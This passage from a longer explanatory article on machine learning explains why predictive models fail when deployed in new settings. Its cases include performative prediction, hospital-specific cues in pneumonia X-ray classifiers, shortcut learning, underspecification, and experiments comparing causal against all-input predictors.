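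Checking calibration, another common test, would reveal the problem with the radiotherapy model. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. Under the new policy only 20% of the patients with fast tumours survive, so the model is no longer well calibrated. But a hospital can't simply require a model to stay well calibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, the doctors' decisions have not changed the outcome for either group. They call such a model useless for decision-making, which goes slightly too far. If the treatment had never helped anyone, a model that led doctors to drop it would leave survival unchanged and still spare patients the side effects. But the result holds for the outcome the model predicts, so a well-calibrated model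 will lose its calibration if using it saves lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to judge a model by what happens to patients after it is introduced.

### People who work on their scores

A bank's applicants, like the bank, can respond to a model. If they know or guess which inputs count, they can change those inputs. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction.

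Perdomo and colleagues simulated strategic loan applicants using real credit records and invented behaviour. Applicants in the simulation can alter some inputs, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. Each applicant wants a lower predicted risk of default but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Applicants therefore do best by moving each alterable input in the favourable direction by an amount proportional to its weight in the model, so they tamper most with the correlations on which the bank relies most. Following a convention in this field, the simulation assumes that changing the inputs does not affect whether applicants repay their loans.

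Everyone in this simulation shifts by the same amount, so the bank underestimates all the applicants' risks but still ranks them in the same order. Real applicants would shift by different amounts, because someone with free time, good advice or savings can improve a score more easily than someone without. A model that used to rank people by their risk of default may then come to rank them partly by their skill at applying for loans.

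When a bank scores loan applicants, an applicant who responds by paying off a debt may become safer to lend to, and the bank should welcome this. But if she only rearranges her credit lines to raise her score, she has changed just the model's input. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of this field, notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, while other approaches start from what people want. A bank can therefore use the theorems of performative prediction to determine whether retraining will stabilize, but not whether its customers have become more reliable or only appear so.

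Yellow fingers predict cancer well as long as nobody is treated differently for having them. If an insurer charged people with stained fingers more, smokers would scrub their hands, and the stains would stop predicting anything. The insurer would then retrain its model and stop using the stains. Smokers would no longer have a reason to scrub, so the stains would come back and predict cancer again in the next round of data.

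## Why can a model that passes its tests fail in a new place?

A correlation can also fail when nobody reacts to the model, because the developer has taken the model somewhere else.

Developers normally test a model by setting aside a random share of their cases before training and measuring its accuracy on them afterwards. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it can't expose one that relies on a peculiarity of the place the data came from, because the test cases share that peculiarity.

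### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays works on images from other hospitals. They gathered 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a standard image network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each version on new patients from the same source and from elsewhere.

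The share of images with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labeling standard was also looser at Mount Sinai, where an image counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

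The results, as AUCs, were as follows.

| Training images | New patients, same source | Patients from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five comparisons with another hospital show a clear drop. The differences in the other two, where a model trained at a single hospital was tested on Indiana images, could be due to chance. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the estimates there are rough.

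Pooling the data hardly helped the model tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested the pooled model on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained at one hospital. The extra accuracy in its overall AUC of 0.931 came from comparisons between a patient at one hospital and a patient at the other. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the rest did, so a model gains a lot by rating everyone at Mount Sinai as high risk. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that did only this, without using the X-ray, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

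That kind of accuracy doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all her patients are there, so the relevant figure for her is 0.805.

A network can rate patients by hospital only if it can recognise the hospital from the picture. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the picture also identified the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided each picture into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions in a sample of NIH images were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals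 take, process and compress their images.

A network can recognise the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia model did so. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
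|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates are equal across hospitals, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the models do as well in Indiana as at home. As the rates move apart, the score at home rises above the score in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue. It is less certain whether the cue also made them worse in Indiana, because with 39 cases the uncertainty ranges for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

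Training and using a model in a single hospital doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell whether an image came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 attempts. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

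### When a cue is worth using

Suppose that half of all patients are ill and a model has two inputs. The first, say a shadow on the lung, agrees with the true label 80% of the time in every hospital. The second, a cue like the metal token, agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training hospital. Each input is as reliable for ill patients as for healthy ones, and their errors are independent.

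When the two inputs agree, the label they point to is correct with probability 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 97%. When they disagree, the probability that the cue is the correct one is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The most accurate rule for these data therefore always gives the same yes-or-no answer as the cue, whether or not the inputs agree. The shadow affects only how confident the model is.

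Let p be the share of patients in a new hospital for whom the cue agrees with the label. The rule's accuracy there is p, while a rule that used only the shadow would still be right 80% of the time, so using the cue is better only when p is above 80%. If the cue weakens from 90% to 85%, it is no longer stable, but using it is still the better choice. At 50%, the model does no better than a coin toss, even though the shadow is still in the data. At 10%, the model gets nine patients in ten wrong.

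The model's confidence also becomes misleading. At p = 50%, the inputs agree for half of the patients, and the model's answers for them have 97% confidence but are right 80% of the time. For the other half, its answers have 69% confidence but are right 20% of the time.

If a model goes to many hospitals, a good average can hide a bad failure. Say the cue works as before in nine hospitals and is worthless in a tenth of the same size. The fitted rule averages 86%, which beats the 80% for the shadow alone, and a buyer who compares averages will choose it. Patients at the tenth hospital then get coin tosses. (A hospital that knew its own value of p could give the cue a new weight, and it can sometimes estimate p without labelled cases.)

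Misleading cues, as when p is below 50%, also occur in sound recordings. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn a new category of sound from one or five recordings. Their accuracy falls as more of the test recordings contain the background noise that accompanied another category's examples.

### Why training favours the easier cue

In the two-input example, the cue's weight is justified because the cue is right more often than the shadow in the training hospital. But networks also learn to rely on cues when the data contain a better predictor. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies simple linear models on tasks that are easy to solve without the cue. The models used the cue anyway, and the paper attributes this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that the cue produces in the training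 data.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result of this kind for a small neural network. Each case in their problem is a row of d values, all of them +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as "exclusive or", or XOR. Either of these values alone predicts the label no better than chance. The third value is the cue, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, and the rest are noise.

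Each training step changes a weight according to how much a small change would reduce the error, and a little more weight on the cue reduces it immediately. Early in training, each step increases the cue's weight by an amount roughly proportional to ½ − λ, where λ is the fraction of cases in which the cue is wrong. This is 0.4 for a cue that is right 90% of the time. The XOR pattern depends on two values, and more weight on the first does not help until the network combines it with the second in the right way. The parts of the network that respond to the cue and to the XOR pattern both grow faster as they get larger, but each step also adds an amount that does not depend on their size, and at the start this amount is much larger for the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that it is smaller for the XOR pattern by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of values in each case, so the factor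 is about 10 when each case has 100 values.

The network's early progress on the cue then slows its learning of the XOR pattern. Once the network relies on the cue, it classifies nearly all the training cases correctly and with growing confidence, so these cases produce little error to drive further learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR part of the network grows exponentially more slowly as the cue's part gets stronger.

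The main theorem applies when the cue is almost always right (λ must shrink faster than 1/log d). As d increases, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. This takes about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the cue.

The theorem doesn't cover a cue that is right 90% of the time, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulation with such a cue gave the same result. With weaker cues, the network eventually learned the XOR pattern and classified both kinds of case correctly, but some of its neurons still responded mainly to the cue.

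The proof covers a two-layer network on an artificial problem, so it doesn't show how often real networks, such as chest X-ray models, behave like this. It does show that a network can miss the better rule even when the data contain one. A developer who tested this network on new cases from the same source would see a score of about 1 − λ, perhaps 99%, and would have little reason to suspect that it had missed a perfect rule.

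### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained in the same way often fail differently. If using a cue were simply the best way to fit the training data, every well-trained model should use it, and they should all fail in the same way when the cue stops predicting the outcome. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training domain.

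Suppose instead that in the two-input example, both the shadow and the cue had agreed with the label for every training patient. A model that used only the shadow and a model that used only the cue would both score 100% on test patients from the same place, so the developer could not tell from the test which one they had. Which model training produced might depend on the random numbers used to start it.

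D'Amour and colleagues tested this on photographs. They trained the same network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also took a larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on 300 million images, and ran the last stage of its training 30 times with different random choices. Then they tested all 80 models on the usual test pictures, on copies of those pictures with the highest of five levels of damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

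| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The supposedly identical ResNet-50 models score almost the same on the usual test. On damaged pictures they do worse, as expected, and their scores also differ more. On pixelated pictures, a model one standard deviation above the average gets about 22% right, and a model one below gets about 17%. A developer could not have picked out the better models from their usual scores, which correlated only weakly with their scores on damaged pictures. A good score on one kind of damage also did not reliably predict a good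 score on another.

These are harsh tests, and the differences between models were smaller on ObjectNet, which is closer to the conditions a model might be used in. But D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical model. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage. The versions' AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two versions with almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

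So a developer who retrains a model on the same data and gets the same score should not assume that the new model will behave like the old one in a new clinic. D'Amour and colleagues see some hope in this, because if several models do equally well in the original setting and some of them rely on better correlations, choosing one of those need not reduce accuracy there.

### Do better models at home do better elsewhere?

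Usually they do. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, credit Miller and colleagues with showing in 2021 that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rise together across many models and datasets. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". More exactly, there is a positive number a and a small number ε such that, for every model,

|Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain accuracy)| ≤ ε.

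Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point difference means more. On this scale, the models fall close to a straight line.

This pattern concerns which models do better, not how much their scores all drop. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, BiT beat ResNet-50 on both the usual test and ObjectNet, as expected, but both models scored more than 30 points lower on ObjectNet.

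Language researchers assume a similar link. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether a language model that improves on one out-of-domain test also improves on others. It first removes the part of each score that in-domain accuracy can explain, because otherwise the result would mostly reflect the tendency of better models to do better on every test.

In the two-input example, a model that follows the cue is more accurate than one that uses the shadow, both in the training hospital and in any new hospital where p is above 80%. If cues usually weaken a little and seldom collapse, we would therefore expect accuracy in the training hospital and accuracy in new hospitals to be positively correlated. This suggests a weaker conclusion than the one some researchers have drawn from accuracy on the line, that harmful cues must be rare.

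Sanyal and colleagues looked for conditions under which the models with the highest accuracy in their original setting have the lowest accuracy in a new one. They found that this required a combination of wrong labels in the training data, models that had memorised those labels, and inputs that were irrelevant or only spuriously related to the outcome.

In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues used satellite pictures of 30 kinds of object, selected so that the kind of object was correlated with the region of the world. They trained more than 400 networks, some of them on data in which they had corrupted each label with a probability of one half. Among networks that fitted the correct labels perfectly, accuracy on the original test set rose with accuracy on data like the training data, but it fell among networks that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly. When the researchers kept networks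 from fitting the corrupted labels completely, for instance by stopping training early, the link was positive again, though weaker. They saw the same reversal with coloured pictures of handwritten digits when they corrupted enough of the labels.

One explanation is that the network has memorised mislabelled pictures from its training data. Nothing relevant in such a picture points to the wrong label, so the network has to put weight on incidental details that single out that picture. These weights may do little damage on familiar data, but when the incidental details change in a new domain, they can push many answers in the wrong direction. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more mistakes to memorise. In a simulation with corrupted labels, larger training sets raised accuracy in the original domain and lowered it in new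 ones.

A corruption rate of one half is far higher than in ordinary datasets, and early stopping is common. So the reversal seems to be a danger mainly for people who train large networks to fit carelessly labelled data perfectly.

Several methods try to predict how much a model's accuracy will drop in a new place before anyone has labelled cases from there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares them and finds that they fail on datasets made up of groups in which some attribute has a strong spurious correlation with the label. When the researchers divided one dataset by category instead, which does not create such a correlation, the failure disappeared. The methods therefore seem least reliable when spurious correlations are strong, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

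### Better on average, worse for many patients

Models that are more accurate at one hospital can also be more accurate on average at a new one, yet less accurate for some of its patients. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such patients and applies it to chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, MIT News, 2026).

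The method, OODSelect, starts with a large and varied collection of models. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 networks to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public datasets, and the new patients came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, which has 71,433 images from a single institution. The researchers recorded each network's accuracy on held-out images from the first four datasets and whether it classified each image in the fifth correctly.

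Next, they chose how many images to select, a number S. The computer gives every new image a selection weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

corr(in-domain accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)².

The first term is the correlation across models, so minimising it favours images on which the models that did well in their original setting do badly. The second term is a penalty, scaled here by λ, that keeps the number of selected images close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues repeat this for different values of S to find the largest set in which the correlation is still clearly negative, which they define as −0.3 or lower.

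Over all 71,433 images, the correlation was about 0.85, a clear case of accuracy on the line. But OODSelect found a set of 50,000 images in which it was −0.83, and one of 55,000, about 77% of the total, in which it was −0.46. With 60,000 images, it was close to zero. In the other datasets, the largest sets with a negative correlation ranged from 6% of a collection of drawings to about half of a collection of online comments. The largest set in Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures was about a quarter of the images.

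A computer that can choose freely among 71,433 images might produce a negative correlation by exploiting chance patterns, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. They selected images using some of the networks and calculated the correlations on others. The correlation stayed negative even when the two groups had different designs, though it was weaker. Random sets of 50,000 images gave a correlation of 0.85, and the 50,000 images that the networks most often got wrong gave 0.80, so the selected images were not simply the hard ones.

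The correlation of −0.46 means that models with higher accuracy at home tended to do worse on the selected images, with many exceptions. This is still a weaker result than the press account suggests, since it does not show that the most accurate model at home did worst on those images.

The figure of 75% is also easy to misread, because a set this large on which the better model does worse can exist even when the hospital, the patients and the cue have not changed. Suppose the two models in the two-input example are tested on 1,000 new patients from the *training* hospital. The rule that follows the cue is correct for 900 of them, and the rule that uses only the shadow is correct for 800. Both are correct for 720, only the cue rule for 180, only the shadow rule for 80, and neither for 20. If 150 of the 180 are left out, 850 patients remain, and the cue rule is correct for 750 of them and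 the shadow rule for 800. The cue rule is therefore better on the full set but worse on a subset containing 85% of the patients.

Checking the result on other models would not expose this, because models that follow the same cue make the same mistakes. It would be better to run the search on new patients from the training hospitals and measure the size of the set it finds. Only the excess over that size would be evidence of a change between hospitals.

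The checks do show that the models' mistakes are not random. Networks that are more accurate in their original setting share errors that less accurate networks avoid, a pattern that can't be seen in an average. This matters most when the affected patients have something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that networks with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. The selected images also differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. Some differences were modest. For example, 68% of the selected images had a label for "other" pleural conditions, compared with 61% overall.

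A hospital with its own labelled images can use such a list to help decide which patients to check separately. Many datasets lack the details needed to describe the selected cases, and Salaudeen and colleagues doubt that every cue a network uses can be described in terms people would understand.

### What a test score licenses

D'Amour and colleagues describe an ordinary test score as a contract about a model's overall performance on future data from the training distribution. For example, the AUC of 0.802 at Mount Sinai is good evidence of how well that model would rank the hospital's next few thousand patients if the scanners, mix of wards and image labelling stay the same. It then doesn't matter whether the model uses the metal token, because the score already includes whatever the token contributes.

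Good test results elsewhere don't guarantee that a model will work in Indiana. To find out, someone has to test it there, on enough patients to give a clear answer. With 39 cases of pneumonia, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model ran from 0.745 to 0.885, so the model could be mediocre or good. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from a varied collection of hospitals. This is better than a single outside test because success in Indiana is only limited evidence that a model will work in Ohio.

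Developers need separate tests for more specific expectations, which D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests. A developer who expects a model to work equally well for men and women can compare its accuracy in the two groups. If the model has to work with a new camera, the developer can test it on pictures from that camera. If some detail should make no difference, such as the position of a metal token, the developer can change only that detail and see whether the output changes. Someone has to think of each expectation before testing it, and nobody at Mount Sinai had thought about the reversed colours.

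Even a model that passes its tests in every hospital may be useless for diagnosing new patients. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH data, many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the correlation might hold wherever anyone tested it. But a patient who arrives in the emergency department with a collapsed lung does not have a tube yet, so the network might miss the condition.

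## Are causes safer to rely on than other correlated inputs?

Doctors insert a chest tube after they find a collapsed lung, so the tube is an effect of the diagnosis. One way to avoid such failures would be to give the model only causes of the outcome. Scanners, record systems and hospital routines differ from place to place, but smoking damages lungs in both Ohio and Indiana.

### The worst-case guarantee

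Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state this argument precisely before testing it. Suppose a fixed rule produces the outcome Y from its direct causes, plus random noise ε that averages zero:

Y = f(X; θᶜ) + ε.

X is the list of inputs, and θᶜ stands for the parameters of the true causal rule, which ignores every input that is not a direct cause. A developer could choose other parameters, θ. Let R(θ, Q) be the average error of the model with parameters θ on cases from domain Q. Let 𝒬 be the set of all domains that someone could create by forcing the inputs to any values at all, while the outcome goes on following the rule. Then for every new domain Q′ in 𝒬,

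R(θᶜ, Q′) ≤ min over θ of { max over Q in 𝒬 of R(θ, Q) }.

The right-hand side is the minimax error. Each model has a largest error across these domains, and the minimax error is the smallest of these largest errors. The inequality means that the causal model's error is no larger than this in any domain in 𝒬.

The proof is short if the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose someone forces the inputs to the values a. The outcome is then f(a; θᶜ) + ε, so a model with parameters θ has an average squared error of

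(f(a; θ) − f(a; θᶜ))² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For the causal model the first term is zero, so its error is σ² in every domain. Any model that makes different predictions has a larger error at some value of a. If both models are linear, its error grows without limit as a becomes more extreme, as happened to the model in Arjovsky and colleagues' example when something fixed the effect at a million.

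The guarantee holds only if the inputs include every direct cause. A model that predicts harvests from rainfall alone will fail in a region that irrigates. The rule linking the causes to the outcome must also stay the same, which it would not if farmers switched to a drought-tolerant crop. Finally, nothing may alter the outcome directly. Mount Sinai's looser standard for labelling an X-ray as pneumonia breaks this condition because it changes the recorded outcome without any change in the patient's lungs.

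### What the guarantee costs

A model with the smallest worst-case error can still be a poor choice for the domain where it is used. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simplified model of skin cancer that has two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus its own noise. Every noise term has a variance of 1.

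In the new population, both causes and the first symptom are higher by an amount t for reasons unrelated to the cancer. For example, the first symptom might look different on darker skin. The cancer produces the second symptom exactly as before. Three models fitted to the old population have the following average squared errors.

| Inputs | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
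| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the second symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four inputs | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all four inputs has the lowest error until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the first symptom has to shift by more than twice its usual random variation before the causes alone predict better. As in the two-input example with the cue and the shadow, a correlation can weaken somewhat and still be worth using.

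The shift in the causes doesn't increase the error of any of the three models. All the extra error comes from the first symptom, because the model treats higher values of that symptom as evidence of cancer.

The middle row shows that an input can be safe without being a cause. The second symptom is an effect of the cancer, but it arises in the same way in both populations, so a model can use it to halve its error without risk. If there are no hidden confounders, the largest safe set of inputs excludes only the effects of the outcome that arise differently in the new domain and anything those effects influence. Choosing this set requires knowing what will change, but using only the causes is safe without that knowledge.

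### Finding the causes by comparing domains

Developers rarely know all the direct causes of an outcome, so researchers have looked for ways to find them in data. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, which uses training data from several domains. If the assumptions above hold, the relationship between the outcome and its full set of direct causes is the same in every domain, and the method relies on this.

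For each subset of the inputs, the method fits a model in every domain and tests whether the relationship with the outcome differs between domains. It keeps the subsets for which the test detects no difference, and returns only the inputs that all of these subsets share. The full set of direct causes should be among the subsets it keeps, so any input common to all of them must be a direct cause. The method may miss some direct causes, but it should return other inputs only when there are errors in the statistical tests.

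In the skin cancer example, suppose a developer has two training populations that differ only in the level of the first cause. Every subset of inputs that contains the first cause then passes. The first cause is the only input these subsets all share, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. But a model that uses only this input has an error of 2 + t² in the new population, because it leaves out the second cause, which has also shifted. At t = 3 the error is 11, compared with 1.33 for the model that uses every input. Using only some of the causes can therefore be less safe than using every input.

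Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the method often returns nothing. They applied it to gene activity in human cells, trying to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others, and no subset of the nine passed. They attribute this to the many unmeasured variables that influence several genes at once. The number of subsets also doubles with each additional input, so 23 inputs have more than 8 million subsets.

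Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids this search. It splits the model into two parts. One part, φ, turns the inputs into a smaller or transformed set of features, and the other, w, predicts the outcome from those features. Training minimises the total error over all the training domains,

Σ Rₑ(w ∘ φ),

where Rₑ is the error in domain e and w ∘ φ means applying φ and then w. It does so under the condition that the same w is the best possible choice in each domain separately.

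Suppose the two training domains in their example of a cause and an effect have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. If φ passes on both inputs, the condition fails because the best weights differ between the domains. It also fails if φ passes on only the effect, whose best weight is about 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other. The condition holds if φ passes on only the cause, whose best weight is 1 in both domains.

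Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult for large models, so developers usually add a penalty for violating it. They must choose the penalty's strength. Nastl and Hardt searched for a good value between 0.1 and 100,000.

A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences between the errors in different domains, which can lead to a different model. One version minimises the sum of the errors plus β times their variance, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the same example, a model that uses only the cause has an error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while a model that copies the effect has an error of 1 in both. With a strong penalty, REx would select the model that copies the effect, even though that model fails when someone interferes with the effect. Both methods select for something that stays constant across the training domains, and whether this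 leads to the causes depends on how those domains differ.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used data collected for other purposes to test whether causal inputs work better in new domains. Their 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task's data is a table with one row per case, and most columns have an understandable meaning, such as age or occupation, so the researchers could consult the scientific literature about which columns influence the outcome.

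In one task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt sorted the 25 inputs as follows.

- They classed an input as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. Four inputs qualified: sex, education, former smoking and marital status (studies have linked stress in a marriage to diabetes).
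- A wider group, which they called arguably causal, has 17 inputs. It includes the first four and adds those that may also respond to the disease, such as weight, diet, exercise and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Six inputs were anti-causal. They include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely, and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a stronger reason to buy.

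The other tasks varied widely in the number of inputs and the kind of shift. In the examples below, the arguably causal inputs again include the causal ones.

| Outcome | New domain | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
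| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained separate models on all the inputs, on the arguably causal ones, and on the causal ones. They used 23 learning methods on the eight tasks with at least two usable training domains and 12 on the other eight. They tried 50 settings of each method, for a total of 42,000 models. They chose the best setting of each method by its accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains, as a developer without data from the new domain would have to do.

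In all 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the new one. The models with arguably causal inputs did at least as well as those with only causal inputs in all 16. Some of the differences are small. In the diabetes task, for example, the accuracies in the new domain span only about one percentage point. The results therefore show that models with only causal inputs did not clearly do better in the new domain in any of the tasks, but they do not show that extra inputs always help.

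In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new setting. The causal inputs had a clear advantage on this measure in only one task, predicting death in hospital, and there the causal model predicted that every patient would survive. Its only inputs were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so it had no measurement of how ill a patient was.

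In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models mostly did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. This weakens the experiment as a test of the theory, which implies good results only for models that include *all* the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal inputs cautiously and surely left out many real causes. The arguably causal inputs provide a fairer test. Models using them lost about as much accuracy as models using all the inputs in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining inputs did not visibly improve stability.

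Nastl and Hardt could identify anti-causal inputs in five tasks. Models using only these inputs were no more accurate in the training domains than predicting the more common outcome for everyone, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This may be partly because of how accuracy is scored. If high blood pressure raises a person's estimated chance of diabetes from 12% to 25%, the model still predicts no diabetes. The prediction changes only if other inputs have already brought the estimate close to 50%, so an input that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can improve it when combined with others.

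Some inputs that are neither causes nor effects also helped. For example, accuracy at predicting who receives food stamps fell in the new region when the researchers removed a person's relationship to the head of the household from the inputs. This input is a proxy that happens to work in every region. The researchers suggest that it indicates the type of household, such as three generations living together or a group of roommates.

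### How the causal methods did

Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that automatically search for stable relationships, including invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, on the eight tasks with several training domains. None did better than ordinary training with the arguably causal inputs. Most results fell between those of the causal and the arguably causal inputs. The methods may have found something like the causes, but Nastl and Hardt point out that the methods may simply have been weak predictors. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier found that no method designed for new domains consistently beat ordinary training on images.

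Algorithms that infer causes from data found none in most tasks. Invariant causal prediction found a cause in one of the six tasks where it could be run. The PC algorithm, which looks for pairs of variables that stay correlated no matter which other variables are held fixed, found causes in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a related but more cautious algorithm, found causes in 1 of 14.

The causes the algorithms did find were often doubtful. Both PC and FCI identified high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt had classified it as an effect. Another algorithm, which they ran on a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

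Since experts can also misjudge what causes what, Nastl and Hardt trained more than 450,000 further models to check their results. They removed inputs from the causal set one at a time and added inputs to the arguably causal set. In each of 14 tasks, they also tested 500 random subsets of the inputs to see whether any did significantly better in the new domain than the full set.

They found such subsets in only one task, which uses data from an online learning tool called ASSISTments. The model predicts whether a student will solve a problem on the first attempt, and each domain is a school. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. That skill is plainly a cause of whether the student succeeds, so here a model did better in a new domain without one of the causes.

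Nastl and Hardt do not explain this result, but they report that the mix of skills in the new schools was very different from the mix in the training schools. A likely reason is that the model had seen few examples of some skills and had learned unreliable estimates for them. The minimax guarantee applies to the true causal rule. A model fitted to limited data only approximates that rule, and the approximation can be poor for values of a cause that are rare or absent in the data.

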